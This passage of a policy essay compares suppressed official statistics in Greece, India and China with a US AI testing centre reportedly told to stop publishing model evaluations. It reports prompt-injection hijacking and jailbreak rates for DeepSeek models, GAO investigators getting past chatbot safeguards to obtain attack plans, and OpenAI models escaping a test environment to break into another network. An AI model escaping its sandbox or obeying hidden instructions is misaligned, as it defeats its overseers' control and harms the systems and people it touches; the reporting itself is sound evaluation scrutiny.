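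Georgiou also faced a civil suit from Nikolaos Stromblos, who had been responsible for national accounts at the old statistics service. Stromblos sued him for defamation over a 2014 press release that defended ELSTAT's figures. In 2021 an appeals court found Georgiou liable for what Greek law calls simple slander, which can apply even to a true statement. Robert Santos, then president of the American Statistical Association, said that a false narrative had made Georgiou a "scapegoat" for austerity (*Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution*, 2021). The Supreme Court annulled the ruling in May 2023 (Amstat News, 2023), and Stromblos had dropped the suit by May 2024, according to an article by Xafa.

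Georgiou's formal independence held up well. No minister dismissed him, and he completed his five-year term in August 2015. But the usual safeguards on appointment and dismissal protect only a statistician's job, and most of his ordeal came after he left it. They don't stop a colleague from making a criminal complaint or a prosecutor from appealing against an acquittal. Greek governments could decline to defend him by saying they didn't comment on court cases, which is normally a good rule.

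*The European Union must defend Andreas Georgiou*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called on the EU to consider reforming its statistical framework in response to his prosecution. One useful reform would be to give statisticians a legal shield for official decisions they take in good faith, along with public money for legal defence. The shield would need an exception for deliberate falsification, so a prosecutor could still open an investigation by alleging it. That was the main accusation against Georgiou, so only the money would have helped him from the start.

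### A board vote or a single responsible head

The appeal court's reasoning reflected a sensible concern that if one person decides what to publish, a government that controls that person controls the figures. In Argentina, the government gained a great deal by putting a loyal official in charge of the prices department. According to Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017), the prosecutor in the 2017 appeal argued that Georgiou had not consulted his fellow board members and wanted "one man's authority". A board with members from different institutions might notice an error or resist a minister when a single head would not.

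But a vote on a finished figure can let a government interfere in a different way. A government can appoint board members as well as a head, and a majority might delay an unwelcome result or bargain over it. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace, since each member can blame the others. At least one member of ELSTAT's board came to believe that the revision was a fraud. If the board had voted in November 2010, the result would have shown how many members supported the figures, but not whether ELSTAT had applied the accounting rules correctly. Eurostat could check that by looking at the accounts.

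It is better for the board to have its say before anyone knows the results, when it can approve the work programme and question the methods. It can also commission a review after publication or publish its objections. The head decides on each release and is accountable for it.

This division would suit AI evaluations too, although they need more expert review before publication. The testers of an AI model have to judge how much effort was enough and what a score means for public safety. These are broader questions than whether a railway's sales cover half its costs, so specialists should be able to challenge the testers' judgments in a draft report. But if a board could also vote on whether to release the report, a member who feared it would embarrass the government or a developer could try to block it without showing that anything in it was wrong.

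## India: an unemployment survey withheld before an election

Before India's general election of spring 2019, the government held back a survey that put unemployment at 6.1 per cent, which the press called a 45-year high. The dispute was about the government withholding this figure, whereas the Greek dispute was about a figure that the statistics agency had published. Nobody has shown that anyone altered the Indian figure, and it was unchanged when it finally came out.

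Suppressing a result is easier than falsifying one. Unlike Argentina's government, a government that suppresses a result doesn't need dishonest statisticians, and it leaves no false number for outsiders to check. It can also publish the true figure later and say that the release was only delayed.

### A survey without a release date

The National Sample Survey Office (NSSO), part of India's statistics ministry, used to survey employment every five years. In 2017 it began the Periodic Labour Force Survey, which would produce annual figures for the whole country and quarterly ones for towns. The first round ran from July 2017 to June 2018 and covered 430,000 people in 102,000 households, according to The Wire.

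The report then went to the National Statistical Commission for approval. *Performance Review of National Statistical Commission (NSC)* (2025), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Finance, says the government set up the commission by resolution in 2005. An expert review had recommended a body with its own statute, but the commission never got one. Most of its members are part-time outside experts. Its secretary is the Chief Statistician, who is also the most senior civil servant in the statistics ministry. The commission's duties include overseeing the release of NSSO surveys and planning release calendars.

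The commission approved the jobs report on 5 December 2018. *NSC junked idea to calibrate NSSO's labour survey with population numbers* (Jha, 2019) reports that Pravin Srivastava, then Chief Statistician, took part in the meeting. P.C. Mohanan, the commission's acting chair, said that by convention the NSSO released a report within a few days of approval (The Quint's *Members Who Quit NSC Never Expressed Concern During Meetings*). India publishes its inflation rate on the 12th of each month and its GDP figures on dates announced in advance, but the jobs report seems to have had no such date, so the ministry could hold it back without breaking a public promise.

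### Resignations, a leak and publication after the vote

Mohanan and another independent member, the economist J.V. Meenakshi, resigned on 28 January 2019. Mohanan told HuffPost India that the delay was one of the reasons and that the commission "was not very effective". They had also disagreed with the government over its recalculation of GDP for earlier years. The ministry replied that neither had raised these concerns at the commission's recent meetings, and it promised to release the jobs report after processing quarterly data up to December 2018, according to Outlook India's *Statistics Ministry Says Members Who Quit NSC Never Raised Concerns During Meetings*.

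Three days after the resignations, the newspaper Business Standard published the main findings from a leaked copy. Unemployment had risen from 2.2 per cent in 2011–12 to 6.1 per cent. It was 7.8 per cent in towns and 5.3 per cent in the countryside. Business Day (2019) noted that the NSSO's figure for 1972–73, after a war with Pakistan and a rise in oil prices, had been 5.18 per cent.

Rajiv Kumar, vice-chair of the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, responded the same day that nobody had finalised the report or verified the data (Scroll.in's *Unemployment data*). But the labour minister later confirmed to parliament in writing that the commission had approved the report, as Scroll.in reported. In March, a panel of labour statistics experts resolved that the report should come out unaltered, because the panel had already approved it too (Jha, in *Release NSSO data on employment without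 any changes, says panel*).

The ministry published the survey on 31 May 2019, after Prime Minister Narendra Modi had won the election. The published unemployment rate was still 6.1 per cent. Srivastava denied any pressure and told reporters, "We have not delayed the report" (Scroll.in). But in January, four months before the release, he had acknowledged "a bit of a delay" to HuffPost India and estimated that release would take at least another month.

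### How well the government's objections stand up

The ministry's explanation about quarterly data doesn't account for the delay. The report covered the year to June 2018, so figures for the following six months could not change its annual results. Kumar also argued that the economy could not have grown by 7 per cent if unemployment had been rising. This argument is weak because output can grow without new jobs if each worker produces more.

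The objection about comparability was better. The new survey used a different sample, equipped interviewers with computers, and took people's education into account in its design. Srivastava called it ["a new design and a new matrix"](*India's unemployment rate at 45-year high!* (2019)) and would not describe the result as a 45-year high or low.

The change in design may explain part of the rise from 2.2 per cent. A separate private survey also found unemployment of around 6 per cent in 2018, according to a summary in the People's Archive of Rural India's *State of Working India 2019* (2019). This supports the official figure for that period, but the private survey added its employment questions only in 2016, so it provides no comparison with earlier decades. Poor comparability justifies printing a warning next to a figure, as the ministry eventually did, but not delaying publication until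 after an election.

The commission had already dealt with another technical problem, which was that NSSO surveys underestimate India's population. This one implied 1.07 billion people, while projections from the census gave 1.3 billion. The ministry had asked the Indian Statistical Institute how to adjust the results to the census, and Jha's sources said that the institute expected only "cosmetic" changes. The commission decided not to adjust the main report, because its figures would no longer be comparable with earlier rounds, and suggested putting the adjusted figures in a separate report. Pronab Sen, a former Chief Statistician, agreed that the surveys were designed to measure ratios, such as the unemployment rate, and not the size of the population.

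A rough calculation suggests that the adjustment would not have helped the government. The leaked rates imply that towns had about 32 per cent of the labour force in the survey, since 0.32 × 7.8 + 0.68 × 5.3 = 6.1. In 2011–12, the NSSO had underestimated the urban population by 18 per cent and the rural population by 5 per cent. If the same shortfalls applied to the labour force in 2017–18, correcting them would give:

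- towns: 0.32 ÷ 0.82 = 0.39
- countryside: 0.68 ÷ 0.95 = 0.72
- adjusted unemployment rate: (0.39 × 7.8 + 0.72 × 5.3) ÷ (0.39 + 0.72) = 6.2 per cent

The rate would have gone up slightly, because towns had higher unemployment and the survey had missed more of their people.

The ministry held back an approved report for almost six months, gave reasons that could not have changed the report's main result, and released it unchanged soon after the election. Suppression explains this better than quality control does, although no published document shows a minister ordering the delay.

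### The consumption survey that never came out

On the day he released the jobs figures, Srivastava said he expected a survey of household spending for 2017–18 to follow in June, according to Daily Excelsior. It did not appear. In November 2019, the press reported that the survey had found the first fall in consumer spending in more than 40 years. The ministry announced on 15 November that it would not release the results because of "data quality issues". It also called the leaked report a draft, as it had with the jobs survey (The Hindu).

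The ministry's main objection was that the survey's results did not match other records, such as those on the production of goods and services, in either the level of consumption or the direction of change. It also doubted that the questions captured households' use of social services. These concerns are serious if correct. An expert committee had recommended better methods and data quality, but in its answer to parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2019), the ministry didn't say that the committee had recommended withholding the results. The ministry gave the same explanation more than four years later (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

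The election was over by then, so it can't explain the decision to withhold the consumption survey's results. But the ministry could have published them with a warning, as the ONS did with Britain's unreliable jobs survey. Without official results, Indian economists could not properly judge whether the survey or the other records were wrong. The decision also affected other statistics, because India uses its consumption surveys to set each product's weight in the consumer price index. The next survey covered 2022–23, and its results came out in 2024.

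The commission has since tightened its procedure. In 2021–22 it decided that members would have three days to comment on a survey report, which would then come out immediately if it needed no further changes. The ministry now publishes annual surveys within 90 days and quarterly ones within 45. But the commission still has no statute, and Srivastava said in 2019 that it "can only make recommendations". In August 2026 the parliamentary committee repeated its call for the ministry to consider a statute, according to Business Standard's *Panel reiterates recommendation to examine statutory status for NSC* (2026). The ministry's most senior official, Saurabh Garg, had told the newspaper in June that he saw no immediate need for change.

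### China stops publishing youth unemployment

China's National Bureau of Statistics suppressed a figure it had published every month, the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities. The rate had set a record three months in a row and reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. On 15 August, the bureau released its usual monthly data without the youth rate (Quartz). A spokesman said the bureau needed to improve its method and study whether students who look for work before graduating should count as unemployed (Gordon 2023).

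Within a day, Trivium China wrote in *Summertime sadness…suspended* (2023) that the July rate was probably another record, because new graduates were entering the job market, but added that "we can't be sure".

The bureau resumed the series in January 2024 with a rate of 14.9 per cent for December, excluding students (State Council of China). It argued that the new definition better described young people entering society, and that the 62 million students in the age group should concentrate on studying (Macau Daily Times). There is a reasonable case for a separate figure on people who have left education, but the change made it impossible to tell how much of the fall from 21.3 per cent was real. Part of the fall came from the new definition, and part may have been seasonal, since fewer people graduate in winter. Publishing both versions for a few months would have shown the effect of the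 new definition.

The bureau has kept publishing the new series even when the figures are bad. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported a new peak that September. The rate was 17.2 per cent in October 2026, according to East Money's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). This is evidence that the bureau doesn't hide every bad youth figure, but it doesn't explain why the old series had to stop before the new one was ready.

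### What silence reveals

A release calendar counters suppression by making a missing result informative. In this invented example, a ministry commissions 100 surveys and withholds the 30 whose results would embarrass it. Without a calendar, 80 per cent of the 70 good results also go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as slow checking or a lack of staff. With a calendar, officials have to plan for a fixed date, and only 5 per cent of the good results fail to appear.

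A reader who knows these rates can work out how likely it is that a missing result is bad:

probability = bad results withheld ÷ all results missing

- Without a calendar: 30 ÷ (30 + 0.80 × 70) = 30 ÷ 86 = 0.35
- With a calendar: 30 ÷ (30 + 0.05 × 70) = 30 ÷ 33.5 = 0.90

The reader at first puts the chance of a bad result at 0.30. Without a release calendar, silence barely changes that estimate, so the ministry can hide bad news among ordinary delays. A calendar makes innocent delays rarer, so silence becomes strong evidence of a bad result even though the ministry behaves the same way. This also applies to AI evaluations, including those that the American testing centre was told to stop publishing, since outsiders can learn little from a missing report if they never knew when to expect it.

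Once readers treat silence as bad news, a government has less reason to hide a result that is only slightly bad. Suppose the possible bad unemployment rates are 6, 7 and 8 per cent, all equally likely, and readers assume the average, 7 per cent, when the government publishes nothing. A government with a rate of 6 per cent would do better to publish it. Readers would then know that silence meant 7 or 8 per cent, so a government with 7 per cent would publish too. In theory, only a government with 8 per cent would still withhold its rate, and readers could guess it from the silence.

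### When a government accepts the suspicion

China's bureau had a monthly schedule and suspended the figure anyway, so a schedule doesn't guarantee publication. Some governments will prefer suspicion to an official figure because suspicion is easier to deny. An official rate of 22 per cent would have made headlines and given critics something to quote. Governments that face a free press and a competitive election usually have more to lose from openly withholding a figure, but even they may do it for a few weeks before a vote.

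Readers may correctly guess from a government's silence that a result is bad, but they still don't learn how bad it is or who is affected. Economists could not have used the Indian ministry's silence about consumption to update the price index. A government can also avoid missing a publication date by cancelling a survey before the next release calendar comes out, or by changing the definition, as China did.

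Delays attributed to data quality can make it unclear again whether a missing result is bad. If the ministry in the example often postponed good results on these grounds, so that 30 per cent of them missed their dates, the probability that a missing result was bad would fall from 0.90 to 30 ÷ (30 + 21), or 0.59. A release calendar therefore works much better if someone other than the government decides on postponements and has to publish the reasons. In India, the Chief Statistician who explained the delay also headed the ministry responsible for it.

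## United States: the AI testing centre told to stop publishing

In June 2026, the press reported that White House officials had told the American government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its reports on AI models. No written order has come to light, just as none did for India's withheld jobs survey. But two expert panels had approved the Indian survey, so the public knew a finished report existed, whereas outsiders often don't know which models the American centre has tested.

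### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration set up the centre inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems, and said it would stay within NIST. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony on 27 May that people wanted somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?", and had added, "we're not going to regulate it."

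The new name dropped the word "safety". The new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. The centre therefore had to both test companies' products and promote those companies' interests abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no such duty towards the employers it surveys.

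The centre's third name, CAISSI, came from Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". He ordered the executive branch to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST had adopted the term on its long-standing web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September 2026, and the centre was renamed around the same time.

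The mission hardly changed with this renaming. NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, keeps the role of contact point and both international duties. CAISSI is also to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The description does not require CAISSI to publish the results.

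In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration did tell the centre to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes this passage in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna 2026). The words "as appropriate" leave the decision about publishing to whoever has authority over the centre.

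### An office without a statute

No law sets out the centre's responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Two administrations could therefore found it, rename it and change its mission without a vote in Congress, and no company or federal agency has to act on its findings. Congress has since discussed bills to give it a legal basis.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. On that basis, Britain's institute has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff. The two comparisons roughly agree, implying a British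 budget of about $80 million to $90 million. Even the higher American figure is about 2 per cent of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget.

The centre gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, let NIST examine major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

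Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the centre in May 2026, which filled part of that gap. The same month, the Department of Commerce removed the section of its website that described them, and Transformer reports that it gave no explanation. Nobody has said that the agreements ended. But a developer that dislikes a published result can refuse to share its next model, so the centre has a reason to be cautious about what it publishes even if nobody tells it to be.

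### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026, the centre lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher. Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

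Letting a developer's former employee run tests of that developer's models raises a reasonable concern, and the usual answer is to keep the person out of those tests. The administration would also have known about Burns's career before it appointed him. His short tenure is documented, but the evidence for why he was removed comes from press accounts, and Khanna was still asking the department for its reasons in August.

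Chris Fall took over and left in July, after about three months. Khanna writes in one part of his letter that Fall resigned, and in another that the press had reported that the White House removed him. The Associated Press also describes his departure as a resignation. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting director, and it still had no permanent head in November.

### An executive order with classified tests

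On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a new way of examining frontier models.

The agencies were to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose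 those partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit. It requires the three lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, on the design of the system. On the most important judgment, which models count as covered, the NSA director must consult four sets of officials, but neither NIST nor Commerce is among them. CAISI therefore had no guaranteed part in that decision.

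The order does not require anyone to stop publishing. It calls for the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention the public. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives no reason to classify tests on biology or chemistry. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined, provided no new money and did not make clear who would do the technical work.

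### The reported instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share results inside the government.

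The *Journal* relied on several unnamed sources (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The sources said some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If any of those officials were among the sources, they had a stake in the dispute. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said only that many agencies contributed to the President's AI agenda.

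Several later documents mention the instruction, but they are not all independent evidence of it. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote about it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. His letter, Budd (2026), refers to "reports" of the instruction and cites the same *Journal* article as Khanna's letter. Neither man claimed to have seen an order.

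Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published work on security flaws in Chinese models lets businesses avoid unsafe ones. His office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The letter is good evidence that the concern crossed party lines.

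The centre did not stop publishing altogether. NIST's website and other public sources show the following work since the reported instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute | A Chinese model's cyber capabilities |
| 28 October | DualChem, which the company Scale published in partnership with the centre | A test of chemical risks |
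| Late 2026 | Practices for responding to incidents | Guidance for people who train and test models |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Guidance on how to test models |

The first of these, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), appeared less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s story. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as an aid for government agencies judging chemical risks. The latest, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

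The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But none of the five items is a report on an American model, so the evidence fits a narrower instruction to keep results for American models private.

It's hard to say how much the public lost. The two reports that Budd singled out as valuable were both about Chinese models, and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never included a promise to publish. Without a list of planned reports, nobody outside the government can count the missing ones, so the lack of a report is weak evidence of a bad result.

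### A ban based on an unpublished finding

On 12 June, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The department did not disclose its evidence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter of 3 August from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026).

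The department cited a national security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). After private talks, it let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to a new model that month after discussions with the administration.

The testing centre had only a small part in this, although it belongs to the same department. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the ban, and that officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, but that the decision came from a struggle for influence among the President's advisers. Nobody has published the centre's results, so the public cannot tell whether they supported the ban. Publishing a summary would have helped the government defend the ban if they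 did, and the public had a good reason to know if they did not.

The senators asked six senior officials to explain which standards the government used, which agencies evaluated models and what part CAISI played. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing and how a company could challenge a decision. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

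### The August framework

The executive order's 60 days ended on 1 August. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Developers could therefore be following a framework that their customers, and the researchers who might have criticised it, had never seen.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the freedom of information law and then sued. The government soon released 132 pages of records from the White House science office. The AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had blacked out nearly all the text. The legible parts revealed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany,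 called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said the lawsuit would continue.

These pages prove that records exist and that the government did not want to show them, but they don't reveal what the framework requires or what role it gives the testing centre. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, which is possible even though the executive order doesn't name CAISI.

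Marcus thinks the administration is regulating AI through the framework, despite Trump's opposition to regulation. The order rules out compulsory approval, so formally he is wrong. But a developer that had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's models within hours might not feel free to decline a voluntary test. The senators had the same worry, and asked what authority officials had to request changes to a model when the alternative was an export ban. If companies follow the framework because they fear the consequences of refusing, it needs to be as public as a regulation.

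### A request to report to the White House

The White House took a more direct part in AI policy that autumn. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Government Executive.

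On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions. They knew of the continuing conversations, but it is unclear from the story whether they had taken part. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

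The ABC News headline, which has staff "reporting to the White House", is stronger than the story, in which the two sources described a request. They did not say which results staff had passed on or whether the White House had asked for changes. The article doesn't name the White House office, so it might or might not be the new task force.

An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. Officially, CAISI still reports through the director of NIST to the Secretary of Commerce, and a change to that would leave an order or a new organisation chart. If staff phone a White House office before they finish a report, the calls may leave no record for a journalist or an inspector general to find.

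### The case for closer control

The best argument for secrecy is that some findings are dangerous. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and broke into another company's network, according to the senators' letter. A detailed public account of how they did this could help criminals repeat it. The government has good reason to withhold such details and to delay a report until the affected companies have repaired their systems.

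That doesn't justify withholding everything. The assessment of GLM-5.2 put the model's cyber capabilities at about the level of an American model released in February, without explaining how to attack anything. The centre could describe American models in the same general terms. Developers have also published some findings from government tests. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic release with their new models list weaknesses found by Britain's institute, but none found by CAISI.

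The NSA also knows more than NIST about real attacks, including secret ones, so it can better judge whether a model's capabilities would matter in practice. Budd acknowledges this expertise and wants the two bodies to work together, which makes sense because the NSA can run classified tests while CAISI publishes unclassified ones. Giving all the work to the NSA would also leave out biological and chemical risks, which the executive order's tests don't cover.

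A short pause while officials decided what to classify would also have been reasonable. But the order's deadline passed on 1 August, and the White House finished the framework that month. If the pause was meant to last only until then, the centre should have been free to publish by September, yet the Associated Press still described it as silent two months later.

Some people also told the Associated Press that a closer relationship with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. These benefits matter because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the Anthropic ban, and even an independent tester does little good if decision-makers ignore it. But the centre could brief the White House without giving it control over publication. The President receives the monthly jobs figures before the public does, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still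 decides what goes in the report.

### The case against it

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. There is no evidence that it has done so. The critics are concerned that it would have the opportunity, because the people who would informally receive the results work for a President who wants American AI companies to succeed, and nobody outside government would see the original findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy.

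Secrecy may also undermine the administration's own goals. The five senators argued that companies and allied governments will turn to Chinese models if they can't predict when Washington will restrict an American one. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory, which roughly doubled after the Anthropic ban. This is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons, but the basic argument is sound, since a hospital that builds its systems around a model needs to know what could make the government switch that model off.

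Not every AI company has wanted a weaker testing centre. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the *Journal*'s story, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI has an interest in this, because approval from a respected public body could help it sell its models, and a centre that needs a company's consent to test is less threatening than a regulator. Even so, its support makes it harder to argue that the centre's work burdened American companies.

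The Congressional Research Service warned that the new system's voluntary review will miss models whose developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many models in government systems would also create an attractive target for spies. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own. The disagreement is mostly about who gets to see how the government judges models.

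### How the centre compares with a statistical agency

The director of CAISI lacks even the weak protection that Erika McEntarfer had from her four-year term at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. No law sets a term for the director or lists grounds for dismissal, so Burns's removal after four days broke no rule. Publicity also protected him less, because far fewer people had heard of him than of McEntarfer. An acting director who also runs NIST has another reason to avoid conflict, because a quarrel over one AI report could harm the rest of NIST.

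**Control of methods and content.** Nobody has shown that an official changed a test score, and the centre still develops methods in public, as the November draft on uplift studies shows. But the executive order moved the main cyber tests into a classified process on which NIST is only consulted, and in August the Department of Commerce dropped its promise against political interference. An outsider who doubted a classified result could not examine the questions, the threshold or how much effort went into the test.

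The reported instruction would have clearly breached the Trust Regulation if it had gone to one of the sixteen statistical agencies the regulation covers. CAISI is not one of them, so officials could tell it to stop publishing without breaking the regulation.

Another federal body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has since published unwelcome results about American models. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported on 18 November that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop GAO investigators from producing detailed plans for attacks. The GAO works for Congress, not the President. All four products were already on the market, so it did not depend on a developer's goodwill the way a tester of unreleased models does. Even so, its findings are evidence against the idea that the government cannot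 safely publish anything critical about an American model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The centre finished its assessment on 8 July and published it nine days later, on 17 July. That is a short delay, but no rule required the centre to announce a publication date beforehand, so if officials had held the report for three months, readers would have had no missed deadline to notice. The draft guidance has a fixed closing date for public comments, which suggests that the centre could easily announce dates for work that doesn't depend on a company's secret launch plans.

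Britain limits early access to official statistics to 24 hours before release and publishes lists of recipients. Most American officials have a thirty-minute limit. CAISSI's findings have no equivalent rules. If the Associated Press's sources are right, White House staff could see a result weeks before its release, or see one that is never published, and their names would not appear on any list.

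**Budget.** A statistical agency's separate budget request makes a shortfall visible, though it can't prevent one. The centre's $10 million is a known figure, but its other source of money, the loan, supplies about a third of its funding for 2026 and lasts only two years. Unless Congress or the department replaces that money, the centre will lose it without anyone having to announce a cut.

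## United States: government evaluations of Chinese AI models

The testing centre continued to publish reports on Chinese AI models after the reported order to stop publishing. The administration wants American companies to win, so it has an interest in Chinese models doing badly. If that interest affected the centre's work, it should show in these reports, either in the scores or in the choice of models.

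### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. All three are open-weight, which means that DeepSeek publishes their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and anyone can download and run the models.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. The centre ran DeepSeek's weights itself, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

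The press release gave these main results:

- **Capability:** The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20 per cent more.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35 per cent less on average to reach a similar level. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini.
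- **Hijacking:** An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than American frontier models.
- **Jailbreaking:** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- **Censorship:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

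The hijacking and censorship results are harder to interpret than the others because the release gave only ratios. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 60 per cent against 5 per cent, or 1.2 per cent against 0.1 per cent, and the difference would matter to a business choosing a model.

### The Commerce Secretary's version

In the second paragraph of the release, before the detailed findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The technical report was more cautious, describing its findings as preliminary and limited to the areas tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

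The scores support only part of what Lutnick said. In a report on another Chinese model that December, CAISI printed these results for the earlier ones, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
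| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
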